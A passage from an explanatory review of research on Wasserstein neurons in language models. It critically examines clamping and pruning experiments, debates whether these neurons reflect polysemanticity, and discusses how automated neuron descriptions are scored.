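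Clamping the Wasserstein neurons mainly harms grammar, and clamping the low-WD neurons mainly harms other abilities. Kong and colleagues describe this as a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries. If one injury harms speech but not memory, and another harms memory but not speech, the two abilities probably depend on at least partly different things. The first injury alone would be weaker evidence, because memory might simply be more robust than speech.

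The pattern is clearest in Mistral. In Llama, the evidence for it depends more on TSE, because clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowered the BLiMP score by about as much as the average score on the other benchmarks. But the contrast with the control is still strong, because the control left both grammar scores intact and lowered scores on the other benchmarks almost three times as much.

Qwen doesn't show a double dissociation. Clamping its Wasserstein neurons did more harm than the control on grammar, but about the same harm on the other benchmarks. It lowered scores on those benchmarks by 0.3 points more than the control did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference also depends on TruthfulQA, where the control raised Qwen's score from 52.3 to 54.8. Without TruthfulQA, the control did slightly more harm, with an average loss of 2.2 points against 2.1.

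Kong and colleagues acknowledge that clamping Qwen's Wasserstein neurons does more damage on both kinds of test, but the damage is still greater for grammar. They also average the results across the three models, which gives a double dissociation because the effects in Llama and Mistral are so large. Qwen may need a larger intervention, since 5 per cent of its neurons must be clamped to double its perplexity, instead of 2 per cent. Testing Qwen's grammar with 5 per cent clamped, against a new matched control, would be a fairer comparison with the other models.

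The control also contains 20 to 50 times as many neurons as the Wasserstein group, so the two groups differ in more than WD. Small changes to thousands of neurons might harm factual knowledge more than grammar, whatever the neurons' WD. A control with the same number of neurons and the same effect on perplexity would separate the effect of WD from that of group size. Researchers could build one from ordinary neurons that do unusually large damage when clamped, if enough of them exist.

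### Which words become harder to predict

Kong and colleagues also measured how the two conditions affected Llama's predictions of different parts of speech in WikiText-2. Compared with the matched control, clamping the Wasserstein neurons made determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries (such as "has" and "will") and particles (such as "to" in "to go") much harder to predict, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

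This fits the earlier finding that individual Wasserstein neurons in Pythia 1.4B often separate function words, since both results connect these neurons with grammar. Neither result explains the other, though, because this one concerns the word the model is trying to predict, while the earlier one concerns the word the neuron is processing. A neuron that separates "for" from "the" would help the model predict the next word, which is often a noun or an adjective.

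The comparison between parts of speech is also relative, because Kong and colleagues first subtracted the overall difference between the two conditions. If some parts of speech became relatively harder to predict, others had to become relatively easier. Nouns could still be harder to predict than in the unchanged model, even if they became relatively easier.

### Early and late layers

To find where the damage starts, Kong and colleagues divided the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four and clamped the top 1 per cent of neurons in one group at a time. The early layers were much more sensitive than the later ones on both grammar tests. Clamping these neurons in just the first four layers raised the error on TSE's negative polarity items by 20 per cent, which apparently means 20 percentage points.

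On BLiMP, errors rose most for subject-verb agreement and for ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can recover, as in "She has two dogs and he has three". Both can require the model to connect words that are far apart. Errors rose less for the rules about which noun a pronoun can refer to and for matching determiners with nouns ("this book", not "these book").

The researchers then clamped the first group, the first two groups and so on, until they had clamped every layer. Errors on BLiMP rose steadily as they added groups. The increase was largest for ellipsis, agreement and filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" is far from the verb it goes with, as in "what the author said she wrote", where "what" is the object of "wrote".

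Early layers might have a stronger effect because they process more of the grammar. The effect might also be stronger because damage in an early layer passes through more later layers, which then receive inputs unlike those they had in training. Comparing each group with a perplexity-matched control in the same four layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Damage at different points in training

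In Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues clamped the same 5 per cent of neurons in copies of the model saved during training. Clamping caused more errors on BLiMP and TSE as these neurons became less Gaussian, as measured by WD. The errors caused by the two controls had little or no relationship with WD.

This is better evidence than the correlation between WD and grammatical accuracy, because the researchers intervened on the neurons. But a model that hasn't learned much grammar can't lose much of it, so the damage would tend to grow early in training even if the neurons were equally important throughout. The controls don't rule this out, because they did little harm to grammar. Dividing the damage by each copy's advantage over chance would give a fairer comparison.

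### Reversing the negative outputs

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues changed the activation function of the highest-WD neurons in four ways, and compared each change with the same change to random neurons:

| Change to the activation function | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero | Large rise, about twofold with 2% of neurons in Llama and Mistral |
| Replace SiLU with ReLU for positive values only | Very little change |
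| Set positive values to zero | Larger rise than from removing the negative values |
| Reverse the sign of negative outputs | Rise from 6.50 to 2,277 with 2% of neurons |

Removing the negative values of Wasserstein neurons did harm, and removing the positive values did more, so these neurons use both. Changing the shape of the curve above zero made almost no difference, so not every change to these neurons is harmful.

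Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign of the negative outputs carries essential information, because reversing it does more harm than removing the outputs.

But reversing an output is also a bigger change than removing it. If a neuron's value after SiLU is −0.2, clamping it to 0 changes it by 0.2, while reversing its sign to get +0.2 changes it by 0.4. The neuron then pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction to the one that later layers learned to use, so we should expect much more damage. Tripling the negative outputs would also change −0.2 by 0.4, to −0.6, but would keep the sign. If that did much less harm than reversing the sign, it would be stronger evidence that the sign itself matters.

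### How far the results support negative differentiation

Kong and colleagues clamped the Wasserstein neurons of Llama 3.1 8B one layer at a time to test whether negative differentiation, the separation of similar inputs by different negative values, caused the damage. Error on both grammar tests rose most when they clamped neurons in the layers with the highest share of negative-negative pairs. Most of these layers were early in the model.

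Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the method could have produced part of this correlation. Like ReLU, clamping erases the difference between two negative pre-activations but keeps at least part of the difference between a negative and a positive one. Layers with more negative-negative pairs would therefore lose more distinctions even if those pairs were no more important for grammar than others. The researchers treat the correlation as suggestive and say that the sign-reversal experiment only partly addresses the problem.

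Clamping also changes a neuron's average output. A neuron that usually gives a slightly negative output acts partly like a constant that later layers can use, and clamping removes this constant along with the differences between inputs. A more direct test would replace all of a neuron's negative outputs with their average. This would preserve the neuron's average output but give every negative input the same output. If the model's grammar still got worse, negative differentiation would be a much more convincing explanation. Kong and colleagues don't report this test.

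### Why the two papers find different kinds of damage

The pruning experiment points to broad damage and the clamping experiment mainly to grammar. They differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Sawmya and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama-3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B |
| Neurons | Top 3% by WD in all three feed-forward matrices | Top 1% by WD in the gate projections |
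| What the intervention removes | Up to 95% or more of their weights | Their negative pre-activations |
| Controls | Groups of the same size | A random group of the same size and a larger group matched for perplexity |
| Tests | Reading, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning | Grammar and multiple-choice tests of other abilities |

Pruning affects both positive and negative pre-activations, and removing the positive ones does more harm. Pruning also damages neurons in the up and down projections, whose functions are largely unknown. It is therefore likely to cause broader damage, even if the negative range of the gate projections matters mainly for grammar.

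Sawmya and colleagues didn't test grammar, so we can't tell from their results whether it suffered even more than reasoning. Two of their benchmarks, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, involve writing out several steps before the answer. A model that often chose the wrong function word could make mistakes in those steps and fail the tests even if it could still reason. Kong and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions.

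The papers' results are more similar when we compare them using the same kind of control. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons in Llama also harmed abilities other than grammar, by about 4 points on average, while clamping a random group of the same size caused no appreciable change. The damage looks specific to grammar only when compared with the perplexity-matched control, which Sawmya and colleagues didn't have. Both sets of results are compatible with Wasserstein neurons being important in general and their negative pre-activations being especially important for grammar in some models.

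### Other searches for grammar neurons

Researchers select Wasserstein neurons by WD, which depends only on the shape of a neuron's output distribution on ordinary text, so the neurons' link to grammar isn't built into the selection. Most researchers who look for the parts of a model that handle grammar instead start by comparing its responses to grammatical and ungrammatical text.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied the usual approach to seven models. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs, they used half the pairs to find the 1 per cent of residual stream entries, or units, whose sizes differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 per cent, compared with 1.68 per cent for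 random units.

The effect ranged from 0.76 per cent in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.91 per cent in Gemma-3-4B, so Qwen's weak response to clamping is not unusual for this kind of experiment. For Mistral 7B, which both groups tested, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a drop of 12.72 per cent, compared with 5.4 points on BLiMP from clamping. But they chose a new set of units for each kind of sentence and removed the units' positive values too, so the larger effect doesn't mean their units are more important.

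They also argue that models have no general-purpose grammar units. No unit was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 sets, and the most widely shared was in the top 1 per cent for 52. Subject-verb, determiner-noun and reflexive agreement did share many of their units. These findings needn't conflict with those of Kong and colleagues, who clamped thousands of neurons at once. One neuron might separate punctuation from other tokens, and another might separate "and" from its neighbours. Together, such neurons could support many grammatical rules even if none handles grammar as a whole.

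*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons, about 1.1 per cent, as linked to parts of speech. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted next word in 41.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent for random neurons. The group is about as large as the top 1 per cent by WD, and comparing the two lists in the same model would show whether they contain the same neurons. A changed part of speech isn't necessarily a grammatical mistake, since both "laughs" and "often" can follow "the author".

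A large rise in perplexity when neurons are removed shows that they are important, but not that they are specific to grammar. In *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that responded consistently to one kind of grammatical contrast and not to others. Setting these neurons to zero, about 5 per cent of the total in GPT-2, raised perplexity on grammatical sentences by 631, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. In Pythia 2.8B, the difference was 16,414. A model with a perplexity in the thousands can barely predict text at all, so removing the neurons may have damaged more than its grammar.

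Duan and colleagues also compared two GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. Their most syntax-sensitive neurons overlapped by only 1.49 per cent on average. However, the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the two models could have neurons with the same function in different positions. Matching neurons by their activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did for universal neurons, would be a better test.

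Removing a model's response to ungrammatical sentences without affecting grammatical ones has proved difficult. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) tested internal features that respond strongly to ungrammatical sentences. Removing these features usually affected grammatical sentences too, often by a similar amount. Accuracy on BLiMP and TSE can't show this, because it depends only on which sentence of a pair gets the higher probability. Reporting the two probabilities separately would show whether clamping makes grammatical sentences less likely, ungrammatical ones more likely, or both.

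Information about grammar is also easy to find in neurons that a model may not need, so finding it in a neuron is weak evidence that the model depends on that neuron. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise grammatical sentences from the activations of small groups of neurons. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough for good results, and even random groups did surprisingly well. Yet clamping random neurons in Llama, Mistral and Qwen hardly changed the models' grammar scores.

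Grammar depends on attention modules as well as feed-forward neurons. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) removed syntax-related units from both the attention modules and the feed-forward blocks, which lowered accuracy by about 3 per cent in models without priming from another language. The attention units were slightly more important.

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which parts affect the result. They found that different filler-gap sentences relied on a shared mechanism in the early to middle layers, but found no such mechanism for negative polarity items. Clamping the first four layers of Llama still greatly impaired its handling of negative polarity items. This may be because the early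 Wasserstein neurons supply basic information about words such as "no" and "the" that several separate mechanisms use.

### Replication by other groups

None of this research tests Wasserstein neurons directly. No other group appears to have published such a test, though a recent or little-known one could exist. Linghao Kong and Nir Shavit co-wrote both the pruning paper and the clamping paper, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

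The group's own experiments give the clamping results some support. The results hold in Llama for both the neurons with the highest MD and those with the highest WD, and the effect on TSE is almost as large in Mistral, which comes from a different developer. Qwen would be a good place for another group to start, because its weaker result could be due to a difference in how the model handles grammar or to too small an intervention. The group has released its code, and Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B are open models, so other researchers could repeat the experiments and add the missing controls without training a new model.

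## Is this a kind of polysemanticity?

Sawmya and colleagues regard the separation of similar inputs as a form of polysemanticity. In *Sparse Expansion and Neuronal Disentanglement* (2024), the first version of their paper, they call the neurons that do it "entangled". Kong and colleagues keep the name but describe the property as complementary to ordinary polysemanticity. One could also argue that a neuron with strongly non-Gaussian outputs may be less polysemantic than most, because only one or a few features have much effect on it. None of these views has been tested directly, since neither group reports how many features a Wasserstein neuron responds to.

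### The argument from superposition

In superposition, some feature directions may be close together, so inputs that contain different features can have similar vectors. To treat two such inputs differently, the model must have at least one neuron that gives them different outputs. Sawmya and colleagues therefore see a high MD as a manifestation of polysemanticity, and superposition as the cause of both.

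Crowded features are hard to separate. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9. To output 1 when the first feature is present and 0 when the second is, a neuron needs a weight vector at least 2.3 times as long as if it only had to detect the first. The longer vector also amplifies everything else in the input, which makes the output noisier.

However, this neuron responds to one feature and ignores the other, so it isn't polysemantic. Superposition made the input vectors similar, but the neuron that separates them can still have a single, simple function.

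Superposition and polysemanticity are also easier to tell apart than the argument implies. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that superposition forces neurons to be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons don't require superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) note that they also arise when features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. With two features and two neurons, each feature could have its own neuron. But if the feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features with a strength of 0.71, even though there are no more features than neurons.

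*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), by Micah Adler, Dan Alistarh and Nir Shavit, offers another reason why neurons might share features. It treats a feature as a pattern of weights spread over a set of neurons. These patterns can be arranged in many more ways with overlaps than without, so training is more likely to end in an arrangement with overlaps.

### Joining unlike inputs and splitting like ones

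Two inputs to a neuron can be similar or dissimilar, and so can their outputs, which makes four combinations. Sawmya and colleagues looked for all four in Pythia 1.4B. They found similar inputs with dissimilar outputs only in the Wasserstein neuron, which sometimes mapped two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to outputs more than half its output range apart.

Polysemanticity involves dissimilar inputs with similar outputs, but every neuron gives many dissimilar inputs the same output, because moving an input at right angles to the neuron's weights doesn't change the output. A neuron counts as polysemantic only if inputs that have nothing else in common get the same distinctive output, such as a high value that most text doesn't produce.

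Kong and colleagues make the contrast explicit. In ordinary polysemanticity, one neuron brings unlike inputs together, while a Wasserstein neuron pulls like inputs apart. They call this a "complementary case" and, elsewhere in the same paper, an "orthogonal form of entanglement". Some made-up neurons show that either property can occur without the other:

| | Similar inputs get similar outputs | Some similar inputs get very different outputs |
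|---|---|---|
| Responds to one kind of input | Responds to full stops, whose vectors are far from all others | Responds to "for" but not to "the", whose vector is close by |
| Responds to unrelated kinds of input | Responds to full stops and dates, whose vectors are both far from all others | Responds to "for" and dates, but not to "the" |

Among the real neurons, neuron 1168 seems to belong with the neuron that responds only to "for", because it distinguishes "and" from various other tokens.

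The table shows that all four cases are possible, but the two properties could still tend to occur together in real models. For instance, a neuron that responds to five unrelated features has five chances for one of them to have a close neighbour. "Orthogonal" would be the right word if the two properties were statistically independent, which neither paper tests.

The MIT group uses the word "entanglement" in both senses, which adds to the confusion. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, a paper on small networks, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) use it for neurons that encode several features at once, which is ordinary polysemanticity.

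### Dividing up the inputs

Sawmya and colleagues developed Sparse Expansion partly to find out whether neurons behave more simply when they receive fewer kinds of input. For each weight matrix, the method reduces the input vectors to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis, then sorts them into 16 clusters with k-means, which groups nearby points. It then makes 16 copies of the matrix and prunes each with SparseGPT, using a different cluster of inputs for each copy to decide which weights to remove and how to adjust the others.

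When the model runs, each token goes to the copy for its cluster. The method involves no retraining, so the same row in every copy is a pruned version of the same neuron. Researchers can therefore follow one neuron through the whole procedure, which they can't do in models trained with separate experts from the start. Sparse Expansion also outperforms SparseGPT alone, but the extra copies use so much memory that it probably isn't practical yet.

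The researchers calculated WD and MD within each cluster and averaged them, giving larger clusters more weight. They compared the averages with the original values for the second up projection of Pythia 1.4B. The Wasserstein neurons here are the top 10 per cent by WD.

| | Share with lower WD | Median fall in WD | Share with lower MD | Median fall in MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 68% | 19% | 70% | 2% |
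| Wasserstein neurons | 98% | 42% | 96% | 9% |

Plots of individual neurons fit these results. Different clusters of inputs covered quite different parts of a Wasserstein neuron's output distribution, while for a randomly chosen neuron each cluster produced outputs over roughly the same range.

Clustering also seems to reduce the number of features in each group of inputs. The researchers made a rough count of features by counting the principal components needed to account for 90 per cent of the variance. Clustering lowered this count, on average, for every feed-forward matrix in Pythia 1.4B. Clusters that needed more components also had a higher minimum error after pruning. Both findings fit the idea that a neuron's task gets harder as it has to handle more features. They don't show that the neuron itself responds to many features, because the count describes the inputs, which are the same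 for every neuron in the matrix.

### What the falls in WD and MD mean

Part of the difference between 42 and 9 per cent comes from the scales, since WD can fall to zero but MD can't. The minimum MD for a Gaussian neuron is 1.18. If a neuron's MD fell from 2 to 1.82, it would drop by 9 per cent, but its excess over that minimum would drop by 22 per cent. Sawmya and colleagues don't give the starting values in the text, so we can't convert their figures this way.

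The clustering may explain some of the rest. K-means keeps nearby inputs together, so "for" and "the" will often land in the same cluster if their vectors are close, and the neuron will still have to separate them. Clustering mainly removes differences between inputs that were further apart. This could produce a large fall in WD and a small fall in MD if much of the irregular shape of a Wasserstein neuron's output distribution came from these larger differences and most of the close pairs stayed together.

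A neuron that never separated similar inputs could therefore do even better on this test. The earlier example neuron, with two distant groups of inputs, separated no close pairs but had a WD of 0.68 and an MD of 6.0. If k-means found the two groups, the outputs within each would be Gaussian, so WD would fall to 0 and MD to 1.18, reductions of 100 and 80 per cent. The same kind of fall would occur for any neuron whose outputs form lumps that match clusters of inputs, so it doesn't show that a neuron was entangled in the sense of separating close inputs.

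Pruning may also contribute to the fall in WD after Sparse Expansion, which both clusters the inputs and removes weights. As a Wasserstein neuron loses weights, its outputs become more Gaussian even without clustering, while the WD of random and low-WD neurons stays about the same. Sparse Expansion shows the same pattern, with WD falling most for Wasserstein neurons. But it preserves the original output distribution better than ordinary pruning does, so pruning is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Calculating WD within the same clusters using the unpruned weights would show how much of the fall is due to clustering alone.

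Sawmya and colleagues checked whether the number of lumps in a neuron's output distribution explained how much it benefits from Sparse Expansion. They fitted between one and 16 Gaussians to each neuron's outputs and chose the best number with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra components. This number was almost unrelated (R² of at most 0.001) to the neuron's relative improvement, which is its error under SparseGPT divided by its error under Sparse Expansion. WD predicted the improvement better than the number of Gaussians, the size of the mean output or the variance did.

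This makes it unlikely that neurons benefit simply because their outputs have many components. But the number of components doesn't measure how far apart they are. Two widely separated lumps need only two Gaussians, while a single peak with a long, smooth tail may need four or five. Widely separated lumps could still cause the improvement, which would also explain why WD predicts it better.

### Why non-Gaussian outputs may point to fewer features

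The opposing argument starts from what happens when a neuron adds up many features. Suppose an input vector is a sum of feature directions d_k, each multiplied by a strength f_k. The neuron's pre-activation is then

y = Σ a_k f_k, where a_k = w·d_k

The coefficient a_k measures how strongly the neuron responds to feature k. If many independent features contribute and none dominates, the central limit theorem implies that y is approximately Gaussian. A strongly non-Gaussian output would therefore suggest that a few features dominate.

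Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, shows how quickly this happens. When n independent features of the same kind contribute equally, the excess kurtosis of their sum is 1/n that of one feature. A feature that is present at a fixed strength in 1 per cent of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 95. The sum of ten such features has about 9.5, and of 1,000, about 0.1. But if one of these features accounts for half the variance of the output, and thousands of tiny contributions make up the rest, the excess kurtosis is still about 24.

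*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proves a related result, that mixing many values in an idealised layer shrinks their excess kurtosis. It also explains why the values in ordinary transformers may not become Gaussian. Activation functions keep introducing non-Gaussian values, and a residual connection adds new values to the old ones instead of mixing them all again. A neuron's input can therefore have directions that are far from Gaussian, and a neuron whose weights point along one of them will have a high WD.

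Independent component analysis, a much older method for separating mixed signals, is based on the same reasoning. If several microphones record several people talking at once, each recording mixes their voices and tends to be closer to Gaussian than a single voice. The method searches for combinations of the recordings that are as non-Gaussian as possible, because these are likely to be individual voices. By analogy, a Wasserstein neuron might have weights that pick out an individual feature.

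There is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons' axes special directions, which researchers call a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this idea using activation functions designed to single out other directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the neuron axes.

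Gurnee and colleagues provide the closest evidence from language models. In their search for universal neurons, they used random mixtures of neurons as a baseline to test whether the neuron axes were special. The few neurons that clearly beat this baseline usually had clear interpretations. Gurnee and colleagues say that the high skewness and kurtosis of these neurons are expected of monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature and are strongly active only when it appears.

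The idea that Wasserstein neurons respond to few features also fits the effects of pruning. Sawmya and colleagues found that pruning makes these neurons' outputs more Gaussian but barely changes the WD of other neurons. Removing weights tilts a neuron's weight vector. If a Wasserstein neuron's vector points along a special direction, tilting it would mix in other features and make the outputs more Gaussian. Other neurons' WD would barely change because tilting an unremarkable direction only produces another unremarkable direction.

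On this view, a high MD is a by-product of detecting a feature, as suggested earlier for the neuron that picks out "and". The neurons for punctuation and numbers in Pythia 1.4B could work the same way.

### Objections to the feature argument

The central limit theorem may not apply, because features in language aren't independent. A word that is a determiner isn't also a preposition, and the topic of a text affects many features at once. A sum of many dependent features can be far from Gaussian. For example, if 1,000 features all tend to appear only in computer code, a neuron that responds weakly to each of them will have one cluster of outputs for code and another for ordinary text. One could call these 1,000 features a single "code" feature, but then the number of features depends on how finely we divide them.

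The evidence from universal neurons, which concerns skewness and kurtosis, also applies only partly to Wasserstein neurons. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than half of the Wasserstein neurons are among those with the highest kurtosis. The lumps of negative outputs in Pythia's Wasserstein neurons don't fit a detector that occasionally gives a very positive output.

Even if only a few features dominate, they may be unrelated, and you can't tell from the shape of the output distribution. Suppose two neurons share the 90/10 distribution used earlier, with a tenth of their outputs near 3 and the rest near 0. One has high outputs only for prepositions, while the other has them for four unrelated kinds of token, each making up 2.5 per cent of the text. Both neurons have the same WD, but only the second is polysemantic.

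Gurnee and colleagues have a measure that can tell them apart. They label every token according to whether it fits a description, such as "is a preposition", and calculate

share of variance explained = 1 − ((1 − β)V₀ + βV₁) / V

Here β is the share of tokens that fit the description, V₁ is the variance of the neuron's activations on those tokens, V₀ the variance on the other tokens, and V the variance on all tokens. The same formula works for pre-activations. The description "preposition" explains about 99 per cent of the variance for the first neuron. A description of any one of the second neuron's four kinds of token explains only about 23 per cent of its variance.

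### Different concepts at different output levels

The four kinds of token in this example all get the same high output, but a neuron could instead give each kind a different output. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report that different concepts often occupy separate ranges of a neuron's activation. They ran labelled texts, such as news articles sorted by topic, through Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 and two BERT-style models, and grouped each neuron's activations by label. For the neurons most strongly associated with a concept, the activations for different labels formed roughly Gaussian distributions with different means and limited overlap.

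They then assigned each concept the range

mean ± τ × standard deviation

where both statistics come from texts with that label, and τ sets how wide the range is. To remove a concept, they changed a neuron's activation only when it fell within the concept's range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than removing the whole neuron's activation, which suggests that the ranges matter to the model and aren't just a pattern in the data.

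Haider and colleagues use "neuron" for one entry of the vector that passes between layers, not for a row of weights in a feed-forward block, so their results don't apply directly to Wasserstein neurons. They found that concepts overlapped heavily in the early layers of GPT-2 and separated clearly only from about layer 5 or 6, while the best-studied Wasserstein neurons are in the second layer. But their concepts were mostly topics and sentiments, and a model could separate parts of speech in its early layers even if it separates topics only later.

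Separate ranges don't necessarily produce a high WD either. If a neuron responds to two equally common concepts, each with Gaussian outputs, and the two means are two standard deviations apart, the combined distribution has a single broad peak and a WD of about 0.05, the same as the randomly chosen neuron in Llama-2-7B. WD can therefore miss a neuron that handles two unrelated concepts, and it can also fail to distinguish a polysemantic neuron from a monosemantic one.

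Output ranges raise a problem with the definition of polysemanticity. Neuron 4457 separates adpositions from determiners. If each category has its own range of outputs, the neuron carries information about two concepts, and someone who counts concepts might call it polysemantic. But the two ranges could also be two values of one property, the token's part of speech, and then a single description covers both. Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active for more than one concept, which would include even a neuron with a high output on all text.

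How many neurons count as polysemantic also depends on how much of the output range researchers examine. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) inspected 128 units in image classifiers and found that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts when it included all activation ranges. Earlier work that looked only at the highest activations put the figure at 31 per cent. Wasserstein neurons often separate tokens at negative values, so a fair test for polysemanticity would have to include the whole range.

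### How to decide between the views

One way is to estimate which features each neuron responds to. Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on the input vectors of a layer, and use its directions as the d_k in the sum above. If v_k is the variance that feature k contributes to a neuron's output, the effective number of features is

(Σ v_k)² / Σ v_k²

This number is 1 if a single feature contributes everything and 10 if ten features contribute equally. It should be lower for Wasserstein neurons than for ordinary neurons if Wasserstein neurons line up with individual features. If they have at least as many features as other neurons, and the features are unrelated, Sawmya and colleagues' view would look stronger. The result would depend on how well the autoencoder divides the input into features, and the formula ignores correlations between features. Calculating how much variance simple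 grammatical descriptions explain would be a useful check, because it doesn't rely on an autoencoder.

Comparing models of different sizes is less helpful. Larger Pythia models tend to have neurons with a higher WD, even though their extra neurons might be expected to relieve crowding. But larger models may also learn more features, so they aren't necessarily less crowded.

A small network with known features would avoid this problem, and Kong, Subramanian and colleagues have already trained one. Its eight neurons had to recognise whether any of eight clauses was true, where each clause required four particular inputs to be on. They then split each neuron into two and divided its weights between them, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. After further training, the original network reached 78.7 per cent accuracy. The split network reached 88.7 per cent when they divided the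 weights at random, and 99.4 per cent when they kept the weights for each clause together.

They measured polysemanticity by the similarity between the features' weight patterns and by feature capacity, which is roughly how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Splitting by clause reduced polysemanticity on both measures. They didn't report WD or MD, but anyone repeating the experiment could calculate them. As the neurons become less polysemantic, WD should fall if a high WD is a sign of polysemanticity, and rise if it is a sign that few features dominate.

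Splitting a neuron also leaves it with fewer weights, and a sum of only a few on-or-off inputs has a lumpy distribution whatever the inputs represent. WD might therefore rise for reasons unrelated to features. Comparing the two kinds of split would largely avoid this problem, because both give each neuron about the same number of weights but only one keeps the clauses together. The result might not hold for language models, which the researchers leave to future work. Still, the test would need few resources, and the two views imply opposite outcomes.

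## Why does this make a neuron hard to interpret, and how hard is it?

People usually explain a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most and describing what they have in common. That description also covers other texts of the same kind, and a Wasserstein neuron may produce very different outputs for some of them. This is a good reason to expect descriptions of Wasserstein neurons to be less accurate, but neither Sawmya and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues scored descriptions of these neurons. The larger studies of neuron descriptions didn't compare their scores with WD or MD.

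### The usual method

The usual method has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Collect the passages with the highest activations.
3. Write a short description of what the activating tokens have in common.
4. Predict the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone, and compare the predictions with the real values.

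Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 for the last two steps and applied the method to every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received passages with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. In a separate step, called simulation, GPT-4 saw the description but not the activations, and predicted an activation for each token. The score is the correlation between the real and predicted values:

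score = Σ (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √(Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (p_t − p̄)²)

Here a_t is the real activation on token t, p_t is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all test tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect increasing linear relationship with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The test passages are a mix of random passages and those with the highest activations.

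According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3 per cent) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did.

Much of the later work describes the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that writes these descriptions. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked. They argue that a good description should mainly separate active text from inactive text, because an SAE feature is zero on most tokens. They compared simulation with several tests that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing, and checked how well the scores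 matched human ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Test | What a model has to do, given the description | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the feature | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | 0.69 |

The choice of examples also affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues used only the examples that activated a feature most strongly, the descriptions were concise and good at ruling out text that did not activate it, but they missed more of the text that activated it weakly. Examples from the whole range of activations gave better coverage, but some of the resulting descriptions were too broad to be useful.

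*FADE* (2025) evaluates a feature's description with four measures. One tests whether a model can use the description to write text that activates the feature, and another tests whether the description fits what happens when researchers amplify or remove the feature. *FADE* found that methods relying on a single measure, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

### A description that fails on near neighbours

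A slightly broad description of an ordinary neuron does limited harm, because inputs similar to the neuron's top examples usually get high outputs too. But if a neuron separates similar inputs, such a description can be wrong about the inputs that most resemble its top examples.

Suppose a neuron has the following pre-activations, and the input vectors of all determiners are close together:

| Tokens | Share of text | Pre-activation |
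|---|---|---|
| Determiners other than "the" | 4% | 3 |
| "The" | 6% | −2 |
| Everything else | 90% | About 0 |

The top passages might contain "this", "an", "each", "some" and "every". A reader would probably describe the neuron as responding to determiners, which fits every top example. A careful reader might notice that "the", the most common determiner, is missing, but a rarer exception would be much harder to notice.

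Suppose we test the description on 50 active tokens and 50 random inactive ones. It is right for all the active tokens and about 47 of the inactive ones, so its accuracy is about 97 per cent. If the 50 inactive tokens are all "the", it is wrong for every one, and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. In ordinary text, only 40 per cent of the tokens that fit the description activate the neuron.

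*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that Bills and colleagues found a real neuron that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every "stop" still got a high score, because the score depends more on recall than on precision. Recall is the share of activating tokens that the description covers, and precision is the share of covered tokens that activate the neuron. For the made-up determiner neuron, recall is 100 per cent and precision is 40 per cent.

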